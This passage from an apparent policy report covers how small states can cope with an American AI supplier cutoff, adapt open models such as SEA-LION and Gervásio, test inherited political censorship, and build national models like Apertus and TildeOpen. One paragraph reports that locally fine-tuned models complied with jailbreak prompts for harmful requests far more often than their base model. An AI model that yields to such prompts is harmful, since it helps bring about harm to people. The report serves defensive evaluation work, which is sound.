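Microsoft and Amazon also promise European customers that they will go to court against any order to suspend services there. They offer compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. Milward told the committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". Meinhardt and colleagues point out that by making such promises, the companies concede that an American order could reach the data. A lawsuit may succeed, but it could easily take longer than the 18 days the June controls lasted. A government in Fiji or New Zealand should check whether its own contract contains the promise.

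The June directive is a good test of these products because it applied based on people's nationality, not the location of the machines. If Iceland had been running Fable 5 in a data centre near Reykjavík, with Icelandic staff and Icelandic keys, the directive would still have barred all the staff because they were foreign nationals.

A cloud run by a local company gives stronger legal protection, because an American court has less power over a French operator, for example, than over Google. In France, the defence group Thales owns most of S3NS, a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture between two French firms, runs one built on Microsoft's. Amazon's European cloud has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower. A country of a million people may have no local company large enough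 to run such a cloud.

Disconnected systems offer the most protection against a cutoff, because they can run inside a government building with no link to the supplier and keep working if the supplier receives an order to switch them off. The buyers are mostly defence and intelligence agencies, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether all of these systems are as isolated as the sellers claim. They may also lack the model that the ministry wants. Milward described Microsoft's version, Azure Local, as suitable for certain kinds of work and able to run disconnected "over a period of time". Even with an ordinary connection, he said, only about 1,800 of the 10,000 or so AI services on Microsoft's cloud run from data centres in Britain. A smaller market might have fewer services hosted locally.

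### A fallback that works

A small state can't prevent an American export order, but it can influence how long its own services are down afterwards. It needs a fallback for urgent work, such as translating the other side's evidence for someone with a hearing within days, but not for lesson planning, which teachers can do without a chatbot for three weeks.

The obvious precaution is a second supplier, and an example with invented numbers shows how far it helps. Suppose that in a given year a supplier has a 4% chance of a serious failure of its own, and there is a 1% chance of an order that stops all American suppliers. For simplicity, suppose also that failures in the same year overlap. The chance of losing the service is then:

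- one American supplier: 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 5%
- two American suppliers: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² ≈ 1.2%
- one American supplier and a locally held model that also fails 4% of the time: 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%

Adding a second American supplier removes most of the risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from a US government order that would apply to both suppliers, so a third American supplier would barely reduce it. A supplier in another country or a model run on the ministry's own machines would reduce it more.

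The ministry has to sign a contract with the second supplier before it needs the service, because procurement and privacy assessments can take months, while the June order took effect within hours. The ministry can send the second supplier a small share of its ordinary work to keep the account, the software connection and the staff's knowledge current.

The locally held model can be weaker than the usual one. On a portal that answers from official pages, retrieval supplies most of the facts, so a modest open-weight model may be good enough to explain a filing deadline. Where open models handle a language badly, the ministry could show people the relevant page instead of a generated answer.

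The other parts of the system need copies too. GovGPT's official pages were indexed in Microsoft's search service, so a second model would have been little use if the agency had lost its Microsoft account. A ministry should keep the pages, the index, its system prompt and any records it must preserve in a form it can move.

The ministry also needs a stored set of test questions with answers approved by its own officials. If a model is right 95% of the time, it will usually score between 92% and 98% on 200 such questions, so a fall to 90% probably means something has changed. The ministry can run the questions every week to catch unannounced changes in its current model, and run them on a replacement before the public sees it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies after the June order, says they may need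 to establish the nationality of their AI users. Almost everyone working in another country's ministry is a foreign national under American law, so it is more useful for the ministry to record which of its services depend on which American model.

Finally, the ministry has to practise switching models. Twice a year it could turn off its main model for a day, without telling most staff the date in advance, and measure how long the switch takes and how many test questions the replacement gets wrong. One rehearsal should fall on a weekend, to check whether anyone with the authority to order the switch can be reached. The ICC had to plan its move to OpenDesk while it was already under sanctions, and months after it announced the change, outsiders still could not tell how far it had got.

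The rehearsal should include an hour without any model. Officials who have drafted with a model for several years may have forgotten where to find the rules, and new ones may never have learned. If the tax office's staff can still find the right page and use it to answer a caller, the public can manage until the replacement is running.

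## How far can a small state adapt an open model?

A small state can adapt an open model quite far. Further training can make it much better in a neglected language. With retrieval added, one adapted model answered questions about Portuguese public services roughly as well as a commercial assistant. But the government still can't see most of what the original developer trained the model on, and it relies on foreign companies to keep publishing new models.

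Among small states, Singapore has best documented its work on adapting open models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, the minister Tan (2025) puts the budget for SEA-LION and a second national model at S$70 million. He adds that SEA-LION is not a frontier model, so Singapore isn't trying to match the strongest commercial models.

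### Choosing a base model

A government first chooses a base model, the downloaded model that it will train further. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put two small base models through similar training and tested them in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained more, rising from 41.5 to 61.8 out of 100, but Google's Gemma 2 stayed ahead, rising from 55.3 to 69.4.

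The base model's licence binds whoever adapts it, and it is easy to mistake which licence applies. Ng and colleagues wrote that they released their models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. But AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*, the description published with one of the models, lists Google's Gemma licence instead. A larger version, AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*, comes under Meta's Llama licence, which restricts some uses and requires the names of published derivatives to start with "Llama". A tax office could accept such conditions, but its lawyers should read them before training starts, because training does not remove them.

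### Collecting text and splitting it into tokens

AI Singapore trained the 70B model (70 billion weights) on about 200 billion further tokens. Southeast Asian languages and Chinese made up 55% of them, English 25% and computer code 20%. The team chose this mix after small trials of 10 billion tokens each.

The 55% was split unevenly, with Vietnamese making up 13% of the text and Khmer, Lao and Burmese together making up 3%. The 9B model's mix included only about 0.4 billion tokens of Lao. The team used its Wikipedia and news text in the regional languages four times, which provides more training tokens but no new information. A country with one small language would run out of text long before 200 billion tokens, so it would have to train for less time or fill the rest with other languages.

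A state adapting an open model also needs the right to use its training data. AI Singapore got permission from Seithi, a Tamil news service, to use its articles. For its instruction-following model, *Llama3.1 70B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct*, it checked that the licences of the example answers allowed commercial use. A government has an advantage here because it already holds laws, forms and professionally translated notices.

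Training an open model on more text can improve its vocabulary, fluency and background knowledge of a country. It can't keep the model up to date when a filing deadline changes next year, and it doesn't reliably erase mistakes the model learned earlier.

Further training doesn't fix an open model's tokenizer. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, whose tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A training budget of a billion tokens therefore covers only about a fifth as much Khmer. Developers can add tokens to the tokenizer, but each one needs new weights, which the model must be trained to use. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer and left extending it for later. Iceland could probably do the same, since Icelandic needs only modestly more tokens than English. A government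 working in Dhivehi or Lao should look for a base model with a better tokenizer before it tries to repair a bad one.

### Continuing pretraining without forgetting

Continued pretraining works like the original pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the software adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Because the same weights hold the model's existing abilities, training on new text can damage those abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this risk, developers usually mix in text like that used in the original training, which is why a quarter of SEA-LION's text was English.

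The precaution worked only partly. Before the extra training, the small Llama model scored 77 on a test of following instructions in English. Afterwards it scored about 59, and it reached 80 only after fine-tuning and other repairs. A ministry that tested its adapted model only in the national language could miss a loss like this.

The usual measure of training effort is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one AI chip. For the 70B model, AI Singapore used 64 chips for 200 hours and then 128 chips for 495 hours:

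64 × 200 + 128 × 495 = 76,160 GPU-hours

That is a little over 1% of the 6.4 million GPU-hours Lu and colleagues give for training a Llama 3 model of the same size from scratch.

Lu and colleagues list 1,350 GPU-hours for the 9B model alongside its 200 billion tokens, but according to Ng and colleagues, that figure covers only the stages after continued pretraining. The continued pretraining took ten days on 64 chips, or 15,360 GPU-hours, so the total is more than twelve times the listed figure.

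| SEA-LION model | Base model | Further text, in tokens | Continued pretraining, in GPU-hours | Later training, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, 9B | Google's Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 15,360 | 1,350 |
| Version 3, 70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 200 billion | 76,160 | 3,200 |
| Version 4.8, 30B | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 150 billion | 3,655 | about 900 |
| Version 4.8, 120B | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | 33.5 billion | 5,973 | about 2,700 |

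The Nvidia models are much cheaper to train for their size because they use only a tenth of their weights for each token. These figures exclude failed runs and staff. Lu and colleagues warn that published training costs often cover only the final run.

### Fine-tuning

Continued pretraining makes a model better at the language but may make it worse at answering questions. Fine-tuning then trains it to respond properly again. Ng and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 9.5 million question-and-answer pairs, mostly in English and about reasoning, mathematics and code. They then used another 7.3 million, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages.

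Native speakers wrote some of SEA-LION's examples by hand, but Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models generated those 5 million. This is a cheap way to get many examples, but it probably passes on some of the foreign models' style and assumptions. A ministry has better material for a narrow task. Its officials have answered thousands of letters about pensions, and their replies, with personal details removed, could be used to train a model to use the right terms and tone. The replies are less suitable for teaching it the rules, because the rules change and the model might state them incorrectly.

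The team also merged models, combining the weights of several versions into one. Merging can work well when the models share the same base. Adding the original Llama chat model back in restored some of the conversational ability lost in training. Gemma's scores for longer conversations in Indonesian and Thai still ended slightly below where they had started.

AI Singapore's May 2026 release, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, comes with a warning that it has not been aligned for safety. A government that puts such a model on a public portal has to train and test how it handles dangerous or abusive requests, which a commercial supplier would normally have done.

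### What SEA-LION gained

AI Singapore measures its models with a set of tests described by Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-HELM*. Native speakers took part at every stage. They dropped English test questions about capital letters, for example, because Thai, Tamil and Burmese have none. On the instruction-following test, a model also loses marks if it answers in the wrong language. These are the overall scores for the 120B model in September 2026:

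| Language | Nvidia's model | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

Adaptation helped most in the languages where the base model was weakest. In Tamil, an official language of Singapore, the model went from nearly useless to passable, while its Indonesian barely improved. Its Filipino improved although the team had included no Filipino text in continued pretraining, either because abilities carried over from other languages or because of the Filipino examples in fine-tuning.

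The adapted model improved on average, but it became worse at generating text in Filipino and did worse on the safety tests in Filipino and Indonesian. AI Singapore chose the tests for its own model and wrote some of them, so an outside check would be useful. A score of 31 in Burmese is still too low for a government portal, however large the improvement.

### Portugal's gov.pt assistant

Researchers in Lisbon have compared an adapted model directly with a commercial government service, though Portugal is slightly too large to be a small state. Its government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025. A large technology company provides the chatbot, which covers more than 2,300 public services. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, describe a competitor they built that runs on their own machines.

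The competitor uses Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that the same group trained further on Portuguese. The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the portal and indexed them by paragraph. When someone asks a question, the software finds up to ten titles that resemble it, and the model uses these titles to classify whether the question is about public services. If it is, the software fetches up to three pages and the model generates an answer from them. Otherwise, the model outputs a request to rephrase the question.

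The test set had 146 basic questions. The researchers wrote 125 of them from passages on the portal, so that each had a known answer. Another 12 were plainly off topic, such as a request for a cod recipe, and 9 sounded official but had no answer on the site, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. Each question also had a wordier version, which brought the total to 292. In the wordier version of a question about how to report an archaeological find, a person explains that she was out for a walk and came across some objects that looked very old.

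A judge model compared each answer with the known one and scored the match from 0 to 5. The researchers also asked each system 61 improper questions that a government chatbot should decline, such as a request to diagnose depression.

| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions | Improper questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
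| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, its base model | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |
| Gervásio 8B alone | 2.56 | 2.48 | 84% |

The top two systems are practically tied. The lead on direct questions is only 0.12 points, and chance alone could move an average over 146 questions by 0.2 in either direction. This estimate assumes that individual scores typically differ from the average by about 1.3 points, since Branco and colleagues don't report the spread.

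Retrieval helped more than the Portuguese training did. On direct questions, training raised Llama's score by 0.24 and retrieval added another 0.61. The researchers didn't test plain Llama with retrieval, so a ministry might be able to skip the training and do nearly as well. But the training would probably matter more in Maltese, since Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers and Llama already handled it decently.

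Gervásio with retrieval scored zero on 6% of the questions it should have answered, or about 15, because it misclassified them as off topic and gave no answer. That is better than inventing an answer, since the person asking can still phone the office, although she may conclude that the service doesn't exist. The system also failed to recognise 14% of the off-topic and unanswerable questions.

The comparison warrants caution. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the base model of the system that ranked first, and it may give higher scores to wording similar to its own. Supplying it with the official answers limits this bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers were also testing their own system, although they worked in partnership with the agency that runs gov.pt. They collected the commercial assistant's answers by hand on 2 October 2025, and its supplier may have improved it since. Much of this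 doubt could be resolved if people marked a sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

The model is harder to run than one might expect from its scores. Branco and colleagues shrank the weights to four bits each, which reduces a 70B model to about 35 gigabytes and lets it run in roughly 48 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for a few users. To test it with more users, they used a machine with ten Nvidia L40 chips and measured the time to produce 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 100 people asking at once, half got their paragraph within 23 seconds and 95% within 30. With 500 people, those times rose to 60 and 89 seconds.

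The 8B model responded to 95% of 100 users within 1.5 seconds, but its answers were much worse. A mid-sized model may be a good compromise. AI Singapore reports that its 27B model produces 49 tokens a second on a single H100 chip when serving only one user at a time.

Thirty seconds is a long wait for a short paragraph, but a machine that serves 100 people every 30 seconds gives 12,000 answers an hour, probably far more than a country of a million people would need. The word "affordable" in the title is therefore plausible, but the researchers don't give the cost of the machine, the electricity or the staff who keep it running at night.

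### Does local training remove inherited political limits?

Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and these models can carry political restrictions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions, while the Western models refused at most 3%.

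Some restrictions are in filters around a company's own chatbot and don't apply when a government downloads the model, but others are in the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models, including open-weight ones, more often refused a request about political activity in China than the same request about another country. It notes that every copy and fine-tuned version inherits a restriction in the weights.

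A government may still face the problem if it starts from the version that the developer has not yet fine-tuned. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that topics sensitive in China stood out inside such versions of Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model.

Training aimed directly at the restrictions has been more successful. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided, and the resulting models refused less while keeping their ability to reason. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) suggests that this is possible because models often still hold the suppressed facts but give them a low probability. A small added module could correct this without changing the original weights, but the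 test covered only 31 facts, so it doesn't show that the method works on every sensitive subject.

Results differ on whether a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's restrictions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's restrictions passed to models trained on its output. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a more encouraging test, in which CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. This matters for Singapore because the May 2026 SEA-LION model was built on one Qwen model and trained on the answers of a larger one.

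A ministry cannot tell whether a model's restrictions are gone by counting refusals alone. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that newer Qwen models refuse less but steer their answers more. Qwen3.5 refused none of the test questions about China but gave some of the most slanted answers.

Ordinary training in a local language is not meant to remove political slant, and there is little reason to expect it to do so by accident. The model adapted for Ukrainian, for example, resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian. Susanto and colleagues test five areas, including culture and safety, but they do not test whether a model leaves out politically awkward facts.

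A government can test an adapted model's political answers fairly cheaply. In *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, Ito and Takaguchi tested Qwen-based models from Southeast Asia with questions from a list published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. A ministry could use the same list, add questions about its own country's disputes, and have people check the answers for omissions. It should test Western base models too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

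### Relying on the next release

Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. With retrieval, a ministry's stored model can keep answering from new pages for years. But it will fall behind newer models, and pupils or officials who have used a better one may stop using it.

SEA-LION shows how a state can limit its dependence on any one publisher. Its versions have been built on models from four companies, all American or Chinese. Those that Ng and colleagues describe use models from Meta and Google. In late 2025 AI Singapore moved to Google's Gemma 3, with Google's help on the training, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. That November, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) announced a version built on Qwen. The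 September 2026 models use Nvidia's.

Each move to a different base model meant training again. *OpenSeal* (2026) puts this further training at about 500 billion tokens for the Gemma 3 version and 100 billion for the Qwen version. The team could keep its training text, example answers and tests, so these outlast any particular set of weights.

Switching models would no longer help if publishers stopped releasing open ones. Companies have commercial reasons to release them, such as attracting cloud customers or selling chips, but those reasons could change, and a government could forbid new releases. The choice is also narrower than the number of models suggests. In the first half of 2025, 39% of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on Qwen, according to the Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish government report. Many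 of the "local" models that a small state might copy or borrow therefore depend on Qwen's developer, the Hangzhou company Alibaba.

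## What have national and regional models cost and delivered?

Switzerland has shown that a small state can pretrain a large language model from scratch. The computing for its model, Apertus, would have cost between $12 million and $35 million at plausible commercial rates, excluding salaries. Apertus is unusually transparent, and one Swiss canton has chosen it to translate confidential documents. But it answers questions about Zurich's public services less reliably than one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and few public bodies are known to use it.

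### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025. USI, the university in Lugano, says in its announcement *Apertus* (2025) that the Swiss Confederation funded and supported the work. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

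The Apertus team published the model's weights, training code and training recipe, along with the scripts that rebuild its training data. A ministry can therefore find out what data the model was trained on, which it can't do with an adapted Llama or Qwen.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) trained the existing 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens and the 8B model on another 4 trillion. The models can now process images and audio, handle documents four times as long, and reason before answering if the user asks. In the team's own tests, the 8B version follows instructions better than every model it was compared with, including open-weight ones. But the team also writes that fully open models still generally trail open-weight ones.

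Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

### What the training cost

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run. For each token, every weight takes part in about six operations, two when the model predicts the token and four when the software works out how to adjust the weights. For the larger Apertus model:

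operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, only 7% higher. They put the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours, close to the 6.4 million for the Llama 3 model of the same size. They add that this is an underestimate, because it leaves out failures, downtime and early problems with performance. With everything set up in advance, they think 4,096 chips could train the model in about 90 days, overheads included:

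4,096 × 24 × 90 ≈ 8.8 million GPU-hours

The team had a grant of computing time on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS, so it never received an hourly bill. For a rough price, this report assumes that a commercial cloud charges $2 to $4 an hour for a comparable chip, though a real quote would depend on the contract.

| | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, 6 million GPU-hours | $12 million | $24 million |
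| With overheads, 8.8 million GPU-hours | $18 million | $35 million |

With overheads, that is about $2 to $4 for each Swiss resident. The same run would cost roughly $45 to $90 for each Icelander.

Having such a model costs more than this sum, which leaves out the smaller model, the trial runs, collecting and filtering text, fine-tuning, and the machines that run the model for users. It also leaves out staff, and Xu and colleagues list more than 100 people who worked on version 1.5.

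Failed experiments also add to the cost. Late in the main run, the team tried a less precise number format that made training about 26% faster. After roughly 300 billion tokens, the model's prediction error rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier copy. The failed attempt may have wasted up to 2% of the run. The team also suspects that the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was too low. The team had no time to test other values at full scale.

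A new version can take less computing than the first. By the same rule of thumb, the extra pretraining for the 70B model in version 1.5 took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 13% of the original run. But new versions need continued funding, and the computing has other uses. In Ibrahim (2026), *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges debate about how Switzerland allocates its public computing, of which Apertus uses a significant share.

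### Two regional models

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, pretrained TildeOpen for 34 European languages, including Estonian, Icelandic and Maltese. The European Union and Latvia's recovery plan helped fund the model, and Tilde trained it on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. Tilde compared it with the 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, a joint project of European universities and companies.

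| | Apertus 1.0, larger model | TildeOpen | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 30 billion | 22 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 2 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Operations, by the rule of thumb | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| Reported GPU-hours | About 6 million, on Nvidia chips | About 1.5 million, on AMD chips | Not in Tilde's comparison |

Training TildeOpen took a quarter as many GPU-hours as training Apertus, but only about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic. Its AMD chips evidently did much less work per hour, so a government that compares projects by GPU-hours alone could badly misjudge the cost of its own project.

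TildeOpen writes well for its size. Tilde had professional editors mark mistakes in Latvian and Estonian texts from three models. In Latvian, they found fewer than one mistake per 100 words from TildeOpen, about three from EuroLLM and almost ten from Google's Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many mistakes as EuroLLM. The test was small, with two editors per language and a few thousand words from each model, but the difference in Latvian is too large to dismiss.

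TildeOpen's factual knowledge is less impressive. *TildeOpen LLM* reports scores on questions from national school exams of 66.6% for TildeOpen, 62.5% for EuroLLM and 71.2% for Gemma 2, a 2024 model. A letter to a citizen needs accurate facts as well as good Latvian. As of March 2026, Tilde had fine-tuned the model for translation and still planned to do so for other tasks, so a ministry couldn't have put it on a portal without further work.

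### How little text a small language offers

Tilde's counts of the text it had left after filtering show why nobody can train a large model on Maltese alone:

| Language | Different text available, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.5 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 |
| Latvian | 9.8 |
| Estonian | 15.4 |
| Finnish | 38.0 |
| English | 397.4 |

Tilde would have had to repeat its Latvian text about 200 times to fill 2 trillion tokens of training data. Repeating text more than three or four times makes a model more likely to memorise it, so Tilde stopped at about two and a half. Even with the repeats, Latvian made up only about 1% of the training data and Maltese about 0.05%.

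The rest has to come from other languages. Much of a model's ability in chemistry or accounting doesn't depend on the language of its training text, and related languages can help with grammar. Tilde gave the languages roughly equal shares at the start and in the last quarter of training, and used the larger languages' extra text in between. By contrast, EuroLLM's developers used English for about half of the training text and Europe's smaller languages for 9% in total, which may help explain the model's weaker Latvian.

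Most of what a domestic model learns about the world still comes from foreign text. Latvia can choose which foreign text to include, as Tilde did when it filtered out Russian propaganda, but there isn't enough Latvian writing to replace that text.

### What starting from scratch adds

A state that pretrains its own model can choose lawful training data. The Apertus team removed data from every website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even data collected before the site opted out. It also removed personal information and any code that lacked a permissive licence. A government that adapts Llama can't do any of this, because Meta has already trained the model.

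Training a model from scratch doesn't guarantee that its data is free of copyright problems, though. Tilde used existing collections of web text, relied on their compilers to respect website owners' objections, and acknowledges that some of the text could be under copyright. Strict data rules also have a drawback. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team used Apertus as the base for one version of SEA-LION, told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to do without some data, which affects its performance.

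The developer can also design a tokenizer for the languages it cares about. Tilde adjusted its own until the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of 17 main languages, including Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. Icelandic and Maltese weren't among the 17 and got only basic support, so Icelanders might still face the token premium with a European model. The Apertus team compared four existing tokenizers and adapted the one from Mistral's Nemo model, because its token counts for the same content were the most even across 55 languages.

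Some choices are possible only during pretraining, and anyone who adapts a finished model has to deal with whatever it has already memorised. The Apertus team wanted to stop its model from reproducing training text word for word, which could expose private details or infringe copyright. During pretraining, the team excluded about 2% of the tokens from the calculation used to adjust the weights, so that the model could learn the general content of a passage but would have trouble reproducing it exactly. The team reports that this worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in training.

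### Do home-grown models know their own countries better?

Often they don't, according to the broadest comparison so far. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested ten models on the languages and cultures of the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway. They gave the models between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per country, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. These are the percentages of correct answers for the home model and for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

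| Questions about | Home model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46 | 73 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61 | 95 |

Of the home models in the study, only the Chinese one outperformed GPT-4o for its own country. Norway is the only small state in the study, and its home model is Swedish. AI Sweden, Sweden's national AI centre, adapted it from Meta's Llama 3 for the Nordic languages.

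The Thai and Nordic models are far smaller than GPT-4o, so it is fairer to compare them with the small Llama model they started from. Each scored about one percentage point below plain Llama on its own country's questions. In the Norwegian test, that is only about one question, so the local training probably did no harm there, but it produced no visible gain either. By contrast, SEA-LION improved greatly in Tamil and Burmese, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how well a team does the training.

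Native speakers also rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. For how well answers about Norway fitted Norwegian norms, GPT-4o got 5.0, South Korea's HyperClovaX 4.0, plain Llama 2.9 and the Nordic model 1.8. HyperClovaX scored higher than GPT-4o, 4.7 to 4.3, at continuing a passage from a Korean novel. Only 15 people rated the answers, so small differences in these scores mean little.

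The safety results are more worrying for a government. Chae and colleagues took ten harmful requests and put each into 75 different prompts designed to get a model to comply. The original Llama complied with 15.6% of the attempts. The Thai and Nordic versions complied two to three times as often, which suggests that the extra training weakened Meta's built-in safeguards. A team that pretrains a model from scratch has to build all of these safeguards itself.

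The models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier and don't include Apertus or TildeOpen, so the study is poor evidence about any model a ministry would choose now. It still gives good reason not to assume that a model understands a country because it was trained there.

### Apertus and a commercial model on the same pages

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, has published the most useful current comparison for a public body. Its ZüriCityGPT answers questions from the city of Zurich's official website. The main version runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and a parallel version runs on the 70B Apertus. Liip's software scores the answers automatically, including for faithfulness, which means how closely an answer sticks to its source pages:

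| Answers to real users, summer 2026 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 287 | 216 |
| At least acceptable | 87% | 99% |
| Good | 59% | 87% |
| Faithfulness, from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The users of the two versions asked different questions, so Liip also put the same 20 questions to both. Luna did better on six, Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve. This gap is smaller than the figures for real users might suggest. Version 1.5 is also clearly better than its predecessor, which gave good answers only 40% of the time.

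Apertus did not cause every bad answer. Its version of the tool used a weaker open-source search component and received half as much text from the official pages. When someone asked who the mayor was, Apertus replied that the pages it had received didn't give the name. That is less useful than Luna's correct answer but much better than the answer from the earlier version, which named the previous mayor. The automatic scores may not be fully reliable either. Apertus got full marks for the question about Zurich's population, although Liip writes that it attached the wrong date to the figure.

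Apertus, hosted by the Swiss company Infomaniak, costs about four times as much per token as OpenAI's Luna on Microsoft's cloud, so Liip gave Apertus less text to save money. The weights of Apertus are free to download, but a small host pays more to run a 70-billion-parameter model than OpenAI charges for a small one that answers better.

Apertus is also behind other open-weight models on general tests. Ibrahim reports that the larger model is well behind others of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Its original version solved 30.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, which puts it 43rd in Codesota's ranking (*Apertus-70B-Instruct*). Version 1.5's reasoning mode has since raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. An engineer at Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that builds on Apertus, estimates that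 the original was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

### Who uses these models

Ticino's government is the best-documented public user. Its official language is Italian, so staff constantly translate to and from German and French, and its migration office also deals with languages such as Romanian and Ukrainian. Staff may use online translators but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a tool that runs in the canton's own data centre, so documents never leave it. Artificialy built the tool on the smaller Apertus model, and about 100 employees were to test it before others got access.

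In the company's own translation tests, the small Apertus model scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% afterwards, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made more difference than the choice of base model, and a fine-tuned Llama might have done just as well. The canton also considered training data in its choice. Its previous tool used Mixtral, a Mistral model whose training data is secret, and the head of user support says a public administration should use software with ethically sourced data.

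A hundred testers is few compared with the 14,000 civil servants in Luxembourg who have access to a Mistral chatbot. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments of Apertus outside the project, and people have downloaded it more than four million times, but neither figure shows how many public bodies use it for daily work. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Liip, which has tested Apertus more publicly than anyone else, told Ibrahim that it hadn't yet used the model in any client project because it didn't seem ready.

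Early demand is thus for translation and search through local documents, where confidentiality matters and the model needs little built-in knowledge. Neither task requires the best model available. An adapted foreign model could do both on the same machines, so the main benefit of Apertus for these users is its lawful and inspectable training data.

### What remains foreign

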